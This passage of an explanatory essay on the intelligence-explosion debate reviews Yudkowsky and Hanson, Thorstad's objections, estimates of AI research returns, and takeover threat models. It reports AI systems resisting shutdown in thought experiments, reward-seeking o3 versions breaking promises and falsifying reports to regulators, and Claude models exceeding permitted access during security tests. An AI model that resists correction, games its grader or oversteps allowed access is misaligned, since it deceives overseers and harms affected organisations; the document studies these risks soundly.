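Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software helped the team a little, but the people using it had the same brains as before. He compared the loop to buying bonds whose interest hardly buys any more bonds.

This was also his objection to using past growth rates. Every invention since farming had come from human brains of roughly the same design, so history covers only cases in which the inventor stayed the same. A machine that could redesign itself would change the cause of the growth. He claimed only that growth should speed up, not that he knew by how much.

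Hanson answered that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had made a large and lasting jump only three times. He therefore thought one more new factor was unlikely to cause another such jump, unless there was some special reason to expect it. He also distrusted Yudkowsky's concepts because nobody had tried them out on many different cases, as economists had done with theirs. But when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his own pattern broke, Hanson put the probability at between a quarter and a half.

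Neither method is much help here. Three or four events, spread very unevenly over some 600 million years, are a very small sample. Yudkowsky's causal story gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and the whole second premise depends on size, since an AI that speeds up research a little may still fizzle.

They also argued about how much growth a takeover would need. Hanson estimated 20 orders of magnitude, or more than 60 doublings, and thought it absurd to expect that in a week. Yudkowsky said he had in mind some years of ordinary work to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude. After that, the AI could build advanced nanotechnology. He added that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it.

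By 2011 Hanson had reduced the dispute to the question of how large the undiscovered insights into thinking in general were. If there are a few big ones, the first team to find one might use it to find the next and get far ahead of the others. If there are many small ones, and they leak to other teams, everyone improves together. The audience at the 2011 debate mostly became less sure, with votes for Yudkowsky's side falling from 45 to 32 and votes for Hanson's from 40 to 33.

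Later events have supported Hanson more than Yudkowsky on this question, though not on every point. Hanson expected people to copy human brains into computers before they could write an AI directly, and he admired Lenat's hand-entered Cyc. Language models instead learn from data using fairly general methods, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected of intelligence. But those methods improved through many small contributions, and only companies with enormous amounts of hardware could exploit them fully. The ideas also spread, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. That lead is short at the current pace but would be long if AI progress became ten times as fast.

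Ben Hoffman's blog post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* expresses part of the disagreement in equations. In his model, an AI can spend its effort on improving its own software or on earning money to buy hardware. If software and hardware matter equally, the AI becomes more intelligent fastest by splitting its effort evenly, whatever the price of chips. Even a very secretive project would then do half its work for the outside economy. It could still get far ahead of its rivals if they could not buy or copy its software.

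### Brains, chess and computer chips

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky used human evolution as his main example to argue that improving a mind does not keep getting drastically harder. If each improvement in intelligence needed ten times as much work as the last, natural selection should have taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He called this version incredibly oversimplified, but a longer analysis brought him to roughly the same conclusion. In the debate, he had also pointed out that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more.

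Hanson thought culture explained most of the difference between people and chimpanzees. Language let people pass on discoveries accurately, and free hands gave them more use for what they learned. Culture helps a species little until learning can build up over generations, and then it helps a great deal. If he was right, much of the gap comes from thousands of years of shared learning and is weak evidence about the returns to a better brain.

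The evolutionary argument has a second gap. At best, it shows that returns did not collapse on the way to human intelligence, but an intelligence explosion requires them to hold up beyond that level. Yudkowsky replied that nothing is special about the human level, and that human thinking has plenty of visible flaws to correct. For example, scientists spend most of their time on false leads, and he thought that avoiding this kind of waste could speed up the intellectual part of science a thousandfold. Hanson objected that people can see a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, just as he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

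Yudkowsky used a 1999 chess game as evidence about how well many minds work together. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won in 62 moves. Yudkowsky inferred that many brains working together achieve far less than the sum of their abilities, so one much better mind might compete with a very large number of people. But voting is a poor way to organise a team, and a chess game is harder to divide up than a research programme. The crowd also played far better than its average member, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game.

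The history of chess programs supports the opposite view, that returns diminish. The programs' ratings rose steadily while their computing power grew exponentially, which is the pattern Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario assumes for most problems. But this evidence is weak because the rating scale is logarithmic.

Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's law depended on whether the engineers designing chips were humans or computer programs. With chips from six doublings in the future, Intel's human engineers could run bigger simulations but would not think any faster, while engineers who were programs would think 64 times as fast. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic but objected that the model was extremely stark, because it left out diminishing returns and nearly everything else that economists include in a growth model. A loop in which two things speed each other up can easily produce ordinary exponential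 growth, or slower growth.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which MIRI published in 2013, collected data on satisfiability problems (a kind of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. Grace tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware, and found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, with hardware responsible for something like half of that, although the estimates were very noisy.

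Grace's result matters for a software-driven explosion because it suggests that software can improve about as fast as some of the fastest-improving hardware in history. But progress in most of the domains was incremental and looked fairly smooth from year to year, as Hanson would have predicted. The figures also describe only the output of research, and judging whether returns are high enough for an explosion requires knowing how much research effort grew.

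### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made the fullest case that returns would be too low. In a 2022 paper, later published in *Philosophical Studies*, he accepts that machines may reach human-level intelligence but gives five reasons for denying that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond that of people.

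First, very few things grow exponentially or faster for long, so anyone who predicts such growth for machine intelligence needs unusually good evidence.

The second is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish near the surface are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. His most relevant case is the semiconductor industry. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that the industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much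 research. Thorstad adds that using AI as the researcher would not help much, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain and not from who is looking for them.

Believers in an intelligence explosion can accept all of this. The modern equations already include diminishing returns, and an explosion depends on whether the number and ability of AI researchers grow fast enough to make up for them. The chip industry is an encouraging example for believers. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistor counts, which is an r of roughly 5, far above the critical value of 1.

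That figure does not transfer directly to AI. Bloom and his colleagues measured effort in money, which, as Chan and colleagues point out, pays for equipment as well as people. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would gain less each time their number doubled. A better chip design also doesn't help until a factory has made the chips. But the example shows that an eighteen-fold fall in productivity is compatible with very high returns, so Thorstad's evidence isn't enough to settle the matter without the other half of the calculation.

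Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks, a point he borrows from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. As with faster coding, if nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up but the last tenth cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Some search methods may already be close to the best possible, which would leave little room to improve them.

The usual reply is that bottlenecks move, so the limit rises again if AI takes over the remaining tenth a few years later. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in which automation can still lead to an explosion if it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. No one has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate, so for now this is only a possibility.

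The fourth reason is that hardware is physical. Chips need factories, energy and a great deal of money, which all take time to secure, and circuits can't shrink indefinitely. This is a strong objection to explosions that depend on hardware. A software explosion could avoid it for some time, but not forever, because there must be some limit to how much a given chip can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

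Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the things that produce it. In chess, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains. Similarly, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, has risen by about the same number of points each time training compute has doubled. Whether that counts as slow depends on how much improvement a point represents. If each extra point makes AI much more useful for research, steady gains in the score could still lead to an intelligence explosion.

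Thorstad's paper is most convincing against the extreme version of the thesis, in which machines are as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice. He concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Chan and colleagues worry about years of progress being compressed into months, which is less growth than Thorstad disputes and would require only a modest number of doublings.

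### Estimates for AI research itself

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made the most direct estimates of r for AI, which Chan and colleagues use. They compared past progress in three subfields of AI research with the growth in research effort, and their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. All three are above 1, so progress would accelerate if AI could do all of the research.

These estimates are very uncertain, however. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort crudely, by counting the different people who had published papers in each subfield. If useful ideas came from neighbouring fields that were growing at a different rate, the estimate will be too high or too low.

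Chan and colleagues work out what these central estimates would mean, starting from a first doubling of software efficiency in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

The date depends on λ as well as r. The calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. This is odd, because duplicated work is supposed to keep λ at or below 1. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, progress still accelerates, with each doubling taking 89% as long as the last. But the tenfold speed-up takes about three years, which would give people twice as long to respond.

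The real r may also be lower than the estimates. All the data come from years when companies were using more and more computing power, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on it. Gundlach and colleagues, whose study Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large models much more than small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, such improvements might run out. But researchers may have concentrated on ideas that work at large scale because they knew larger scale was coming. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had reason to look for different ideas.

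Other considerations suggest that returns could be higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after an AI's main training, such as better tools. As Ord noticed, they also treat a cleverer AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs. A million mediocre researchers might never do what one brilliant researcher can, and if so, gains in ability are worth more than these estimates imply.

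### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

An AI company could soon have far more automated researchers than it can run experiments for. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. An AI used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If expert-level AI needed no more tokens than this, the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They would all have to share a limited number of chips to test their ideas.

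These tests use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and that experiments used nearly all the rest.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, but whether this solves the problem depends on how large the experiments must be. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, they can run ten times as many on the same chips. But if they must test each idea on a model nearly as powerful as the best one, the experiments grow along with the best models. The company can then run only about as many useful tests as before, however many AI researchers it has.

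Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which description is right in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The relative prices of labour and computing power have changed over the years, so they looked at whether leading AI companies used more of whichever had become cheaper. If the companies did, one can replace the other fairly easily. The answer depended on how Whitfill and Wu treated experiments. In a simple version of the analysis, labour could readily replace computing power. In a version where experiments have to keep up with the size of the leading models, labour could hardly replace computing power at all, which would make a software explosion impossible.

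The data covered too few companies and years to show which version was correct. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, so experiments need not always be near the frontier. AI might also get better at choosing which experiments to run. But an idea that works in a small model sometimes fails in a big one, and nobody outside the companies knows how often.

AI could also run out of easy things to improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this would lead to a growth spurt followed by a stall. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Likewise, if two steps in training use equal resources and AI eliminates almost all of what one step uses, further work on that step achieves almost nothing. AI is best at improving things that are quick to check, so early gains may come from the parts with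 the least room for improvement.

### How close the loop was in 2026

Instead of assuming full automation, Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the loop could already keep itself accelerating if staff and computing power stopped growing. Their calculation has three steps:

1. In the past, AI software became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled. A given percentage increase in effort therefore buys about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
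2. Software that is three times as efficient makes the next models about seven points better on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points have to roughly triple the research effort again. Each point must therefore be worth about 15% more research productivity.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to the newer model made research there 15% more productive.

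The best available evidence suggests that the real figure is around 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the gain. Research also speeds up less than the staff do, because it depends on computing power too. If people's work makes up a third of the total input to research, as salaries do in one estimate of the cost of training models, the figure drops to about 3%.

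A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, each 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, until the total is about 2.5%. AI can therefore double the pace of progress while that progress still depends on a growing supply of chips and people, so the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic does not show that an explosion has begun.

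The threshold is about as uncertain as the measurement. It is based on software becoming three times as efficient each year, but one recent estimate covering all parts of AI development is tenfold. With that number and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure. If companies' research effort has also been growing faster than the paper assumes, the threshold goes back up. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and AI's contribution to research probably grew fastest towards the end. The loop was most likely still too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, but the margin may have been small.

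Whitfill and Wu both worked on the study of experiments and the 2026 paper, and Whitfill also worked on the estimate of r. These results also draw on much of the same public data, so their agreement about what is uncertain is more informative than their agreement about the numbers.

### What companies would have to disclose

A few numbers from inside the companies would narrow the range considerably. The first is how fast their software has been improving since 2024. Outsiders estimate this by comparing models' performance with the computing power used to build them, but companies have mostly stopped publishing how much computing power they use.

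Another is how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. A company that spends sensibly will spend most on whatever contributes most, so the shares give a rough idea of how much AI contributes. On one set of assumptions in Cunningham and colleagues, the 15% threshold requires that running AI takes up between half and all of the research budget. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not publish the share itself. The share must have started at 1% or less, and it could have ended anywhere from a small fraction of a percent to nearly 100%.

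A company could help settle the dispute about experiments by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI systems in place of some of the researchers could reduce the cost. If teams with twice the labour and the same chips did nearly as well as teams with twice as much of both, computing power would not be much of a bottleneck. If they did hardly better than before, a software explosion would probably stall, even with AI doing all the work. A much cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

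## Why speed was thought to make mistakes permanent

Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that a fast takeoff could be good or bad, depending on what the AI was trying to do. The third premise therefore depends not only on speed but also on the claims that a very capable AI can have terrible goals and that it will have some reason to resist correction.

### Goals, and what almost any goal requires

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will", is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could be brilliant at physics and persuasion, and use both to make paperclips. Studying human morality would help it predict what people will do, but would not give it a reason to be good.

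Some philosophers object that a mind clever enough to understand morality would be motivated by it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky assumed in 2000. A more practical objection is that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, and engineers don't pick at random from all the possible ones. Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, made a version of this point in a 2013 discussion that MIRI transcribed. He accepted that most conceivable AIs might be paperclip maximisers "in some mathematical sense", but suggested that whether an AI is safe might be correlated with whether it works at all. Yudkowsky replied that although a safe AI has to work, an AI can work without being safe. This is logically correct, but the correlation could still be strong if the training that makes an AI useful also gives it decent goals. The thesis removes one reason for confidence that an AI's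 goals will be good, but does not show that bad goals are likely.

MIRI also argued that such mistakes were likely because human values are fragile. Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI that gets everything people care about right except consciousness. He thought the resulting civilisation, however splendid, would be worth nothing rather than 99% of the ideal, because nobody would be there to experience it.

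Omohundro's convergent drives, which Bostrom developed in the same 2012 paper, are the reason to expect resistance. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it by continuing to exist, keeping its present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky described an AI that wants to build the highest possible stack of red blocks and has a shutdown button. If someone presses the button, the stack will be lower, so the AI has a reason to remove the button.

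Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, proposed a fixed rule under which the AI builds the stack as high as it can but must always shut down when the signal arrives. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could obey this rule perfectly and still put its hand between the person and the button, so that the signal never arrived. Steinhardt agreed that it would. He thought other problems had to come first, such as how an AI should reason about a world that it is part of.

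All of this assumes an AI that chooses actions by how well they serve a lasting goal. Steinhardt thought that the standard theory of such agents was a bad framework for AI. Yudkowsky answered that a paperclip maximiser could start out as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into a proper agent, but neither Steinhardt nor Amodei believed this. Drexler later objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that studies of superintelligence had borrowed their picture of AI as a goal-directed agent from an idealised model of human decision makers. The argument for convergent drives is strong for a system that pursues one aim over a long period but weak for one that answers a question and stops.

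### What speed adds

If an AI with bad goals became more capable over several decades, people would probably catch it lying or cheating while it was too weak to do much harm, and they would build the next one differently. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected AI disasters to grow gradually, in a trend people could plot on a chart. He didn't expect this, because he thought the important problems would appear only after an AI had started to improve itself rapidly.

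A fast takeoff also leaves less time to notice a problem and act on it. Wiener worried about this with machines that act quickly, and the concern is stronger for machines that change quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes a scenario in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years. People would face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about matters such as new weapons of mass destruction and the moral status of digital beings. This would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners asked, because the owners could still make bad decisions in a hurry.

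The third effect, which Yudkowsky cared about most, is that people test a rapidly improving AI at one level of ability and then rely on it at another. He called this the problem of context change. A weak AI that is honest in every test might be honest because it values honesty, or because it can't yet lie well enough to gain anything by it. The tests give the same result either way, and the difference matters only once the AI is stronger. Slow progress has this problem too, since every new model is partly untested, but the steps are smaller, so the last test is a better guide to how the new model will behave.

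These effects can make a mistake permanent only if the AI, or whoever controls it, can prevent people from undoing it. For example, a chess program that suddenly got better at chess would not endanger anybody.

### Five people argue about it, October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three sympathetic critics. These were Steinhardt, Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic and now runs it) and Holden Karnofsky, who co-headed the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript it published, so the quotations may not be word for word.

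They first discussed whether safety has to be part of an AI's design from the start. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing safety techniques to a project about to finish an AGI, because he knew of no way to turn a powerful system made of "arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser compared this with autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture from the beginning because they need guarantees about how it will behave. He guessed that the fastest route to AGI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI, which nobody thinking about safety first would choose.

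Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people do, the later in development they can apply it. In his view, building safety in from the start needs the least research, but it means persuading far more AI developers to change how they work.

Amodei asked whether it would be dangerous for a larger AI to include a module whose inner workings nobody can follow because it learned from data, such as a vision system built by Google. Yudkowsky's answer depended on the module's job. He was happy to include an opaque module that only forms beliefs, such as one that recognises objects. He worried more about a module that chooses actions, and most about one that chooses how the AI rewrites itself, because an error there could permanently distort the AI's purpose.

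Yudkowsky then went through the methods of the day. "All the statistical machine learning stuff, fine," he said. Systems that learned how to act were "basically fine" too, as long as nobody used them to decide on changes to themselves. He limited this to their present level of power, and said he would be much more worried about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon. Today's language models also learn how to act, but they help to write the code that trains their successors, and they run on vastly more computing power than anything in 2013. His remark therefore doesn't show that he would have approved of them.

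But he was wrong about where the field was going. He thought neural networks had "lost" and that researchers now preferred methods whose workings they could inspect. Steinhardt told him neural networks were "the hottest thing around".

The longest disagreement was over testing. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky distrusted all statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them exactly as stated. After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel whose contents do not change, he would accept that the next draw had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. But if an AI passes 10,000 tests in simulation and then acts in the real world as a superintelligence, its real-world behavior is like a draw from a different barrel. He doubted that the tests could justify even 90% confidence in that behavior.

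Self-modification gave him another reason to want something closer to proof. If every rewrite has a small independent chance of damaging the AI's goals, the risk accumulates. At 0.1% per rewrite, the goals have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. He wanted self-modification to be as reliable as a proof, though he agreed that the outside world was too uncertain to prove theorems about. His concern makes most sense for a seed AI that rewrites itself thousands of times. At the same error rate, a company that trains a dozen successors has about a 1% chance of damage, and its staff can examine each model before they use it to build the next.

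Yudkowsky's example of changed context was an AI that aims to make people smile. It makes people happy while that is the only way to get smiles, but once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it covers everything in them. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought it must have a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky said they had misunderstood him. In his example, the AI knew the difference between happiness and a smile all along and its goal never changed, but the programmers had misread that goal.

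Steinhardt replied that the world changes constantly, so an AI that could not cope with new circumstances would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei asked how large the gap could be between a fault that cripples an AI and one that leaves it both capable and harmful. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing beliefs from values. An AI with a false belief makes bad predictions, so "reality bites back" and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error. But if 10% of its values are wrong, this causes no bad predictions, so the other 90% has no evidence of the error. This is the best reply in the transcript to the hope that safety and competence go together, because it explains why competence might correct false beliefs but not wrong values.

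The two sides also disagreed about what an AI would learn about human wishes. Steinhardt expected it to form a concept of what people really want, just to predict them, although nothing would connect that concept to its actions. Yudkowsky thought it would naturally form a concept of whatever makes people approve, including all the ways of fooling them.

Steinhardt also thought that people had good commercial reasons to work out how an AI could learn its goals from humans. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. Less than four years later, in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Companies later used it to turn language models into assistants. The method was an advance on the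 problem Steinhardt described, but it rewards what people approve of, so Yudkowsky's worry about an AI fooling them still applies.

Near the end they discussed whether governments would react to a danger from AI. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to get action on a technology once people recognised it as dangerous, and Amodei believed that the American military's research agency had once declined to fund synthetic biology because it was dangerous. Yudkowsky ranked threats from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand only the first three. He was too pessimistic, since the British government now has an AI Security Institute that tests new models, but one institute provides much less control than Karnofsky had in mind.

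### Tools instead of agents

Karnofsky (2012) had already suggested a way around the problem of goals. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised the institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity. According to the definitions reproduced in *Tools versus agents*, an agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool tells its user what the action is, what it would probably lead to and what the alternatives are. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than people do but leaves the driving to them. If someone asks a tool how to prevent human suffering and the top result is to kill everyone, they can move on to the next result.

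Muehlhauser, who saw a draft, admitted the institute had not answered this point clearly in writing. The 2013 transcript contains a fuller reply. Yudkowsky thought a very powerful planning tool would be nearly as dangerous as an agent, because its users would have to follow plans they didn't understand. For example, they might ask for a design to help cure malaria. The design would work, but one component would be a small AI labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the explanation would be too long for anyone to follow.

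Amodei suggested asking the tool to predict the results of its plan. The predictions would differ greatly if the design included an extra AI, so people would notice. They could also ask what the world would be like in 20 years. Yudkowsky imagined the tool answering that nanomachines would consume the Earth in 19 years if people switched it off. Amodei said they should switch it off anyway, unless they had very good reason to trust it. Muehlhauser objected that this left people trying to outsmart a superintelligence.

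Yudkowsky and Amodei came close to agreeing on the central issue in their dispute. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because people had found it easier to see what an AI was thinking. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate.

Yudkowsky also said that an AI that had no goals and only answered questions might be possible, but would take 50 years longer to develop than Friendly AI. He expected AIs to help design AGI, and did not see how one without goals could help. Amodei and Steinhardt pointed out that compilers and proof assistants already helped programmers. They turned out to be closer to the truth, since language models could answer questions in ordinary English and help with programming before anyone had built a Friendly AI.

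Karnofsky's proposal has not done well either. Turning a tool into an agent takes little more than a program that carries out the model's recommendations, and customers will pay for finished work, so companies sell the same models as both advisers and agents.

Karnofsky's more lasting argument was about timing. He thought that the philosophical problems were real but extremely hard, and that people should work on them later, when they had advanced AI to experiment on and to help them. In MIRI's summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky replies that AI may develop so fast that by the time the tools are good enough, there is no time left to use them. Karnofsky's plan is sensible if a useful AI research assistant arrives several years before a superintelligence, but a few weeks would be hopelessly short.

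### What weaker systems have shown

Researchers can now test systems far from superintelligent for the failures that Yudkowsky predicted. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts. The model might learn to do what its makers want, or it might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second outcome reward-seeking. The two outcomes look identical as long as the grader rewards what the makers want.

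Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what models believe. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy does what its documents say the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

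They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
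|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators, had a similar result. The researchers also measured harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to favour the grader rose during training, while its preferences among the other parties changed little. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a late version of the model that answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and given a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones.

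These models were unfinished, and researchers had planted beliefs in them, so the percentages do not describe what a released model does. To check the method, the team also tested it on models they had trained to please one particular party. It usually identified that party, but did worse with models trained to please users.

The late version of o3 would look very honest to anyone who tested it while it believed that honesty was being graded. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's changed context, except that the model's beliefs about grading change while its ability stays the same. The result also fits his guess that an AI would learn what wins approval. Steinhardt was right too, since some of the model's written reasoning shows that it knew what the leadership wanted and did something else. But the study is evidence against the third premise, because researchers found this tendency in a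 system too weak to cause a catastrophe, watched it grow and published the results. People normally learn from small failures in this way.

Some failures have already happened outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In a separate British test, the testers deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs, and affected real people and organisations.

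These problems appeared before any superintelligence existed, and the damage was limited, but people were slow to notice them. One of the four cases dates from January 2026, and Anthropic's first search missed it. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, then searched about 481 million more records to check for other cases as serious. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, the length of task that AI can complete nearly quadruples in seven months. Small failures are useful warnings only if people find them before the next few models arrive. Yudkowsky would probably say that they may also be the wrong failures to learn from, if the dangerous ones appear only in much more capable systems.

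In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its present models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through bad goals. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models, the kind of inference that a change of context undermines. It also cites direct tests of the new models and experiments in which it deliberately tried to produce bad goals. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

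In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but disagreed with much of Anthropic's reasoning. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

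If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they improve, unless something else keeps them safe. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so it may not be obvious when the models are no longer weak enough to be safe.

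## How much time safety research would have

If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, safety researchers have only until the models become strong to finish their work. The fourth premise is that this will not be long enough. Judging it requires estimating when AI will become dangerous and how much work has to be finished before then. In 2013 there were plenty of estimates of the date but almost none of the amount of work.

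### Forecasts of human-level AI

Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. Muehlhauser (2016), who had by then moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, tracked down this and many other early forecasts. Good named 1978 in his 1962 chapter, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. The machines he described differed somewhat, but between 1959 and 1970 his central estimate moved back by about 15 years.

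People often use guesses like these to argue that AI researchers always promise too much. Muehlhauser agrees that some founders of the field were far too optimistic between 1956 and 1973, but he found that later writers have exaggerated the best-known examples. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, including some kinds of problem solving. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

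The 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more cautious. Of those who gave a date for adult human-level intelligence in computers, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The last group turned out to be right, since computers had not reached that level by 2022. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. So the history contains only one clear episode of over-optimism about human-level AI.

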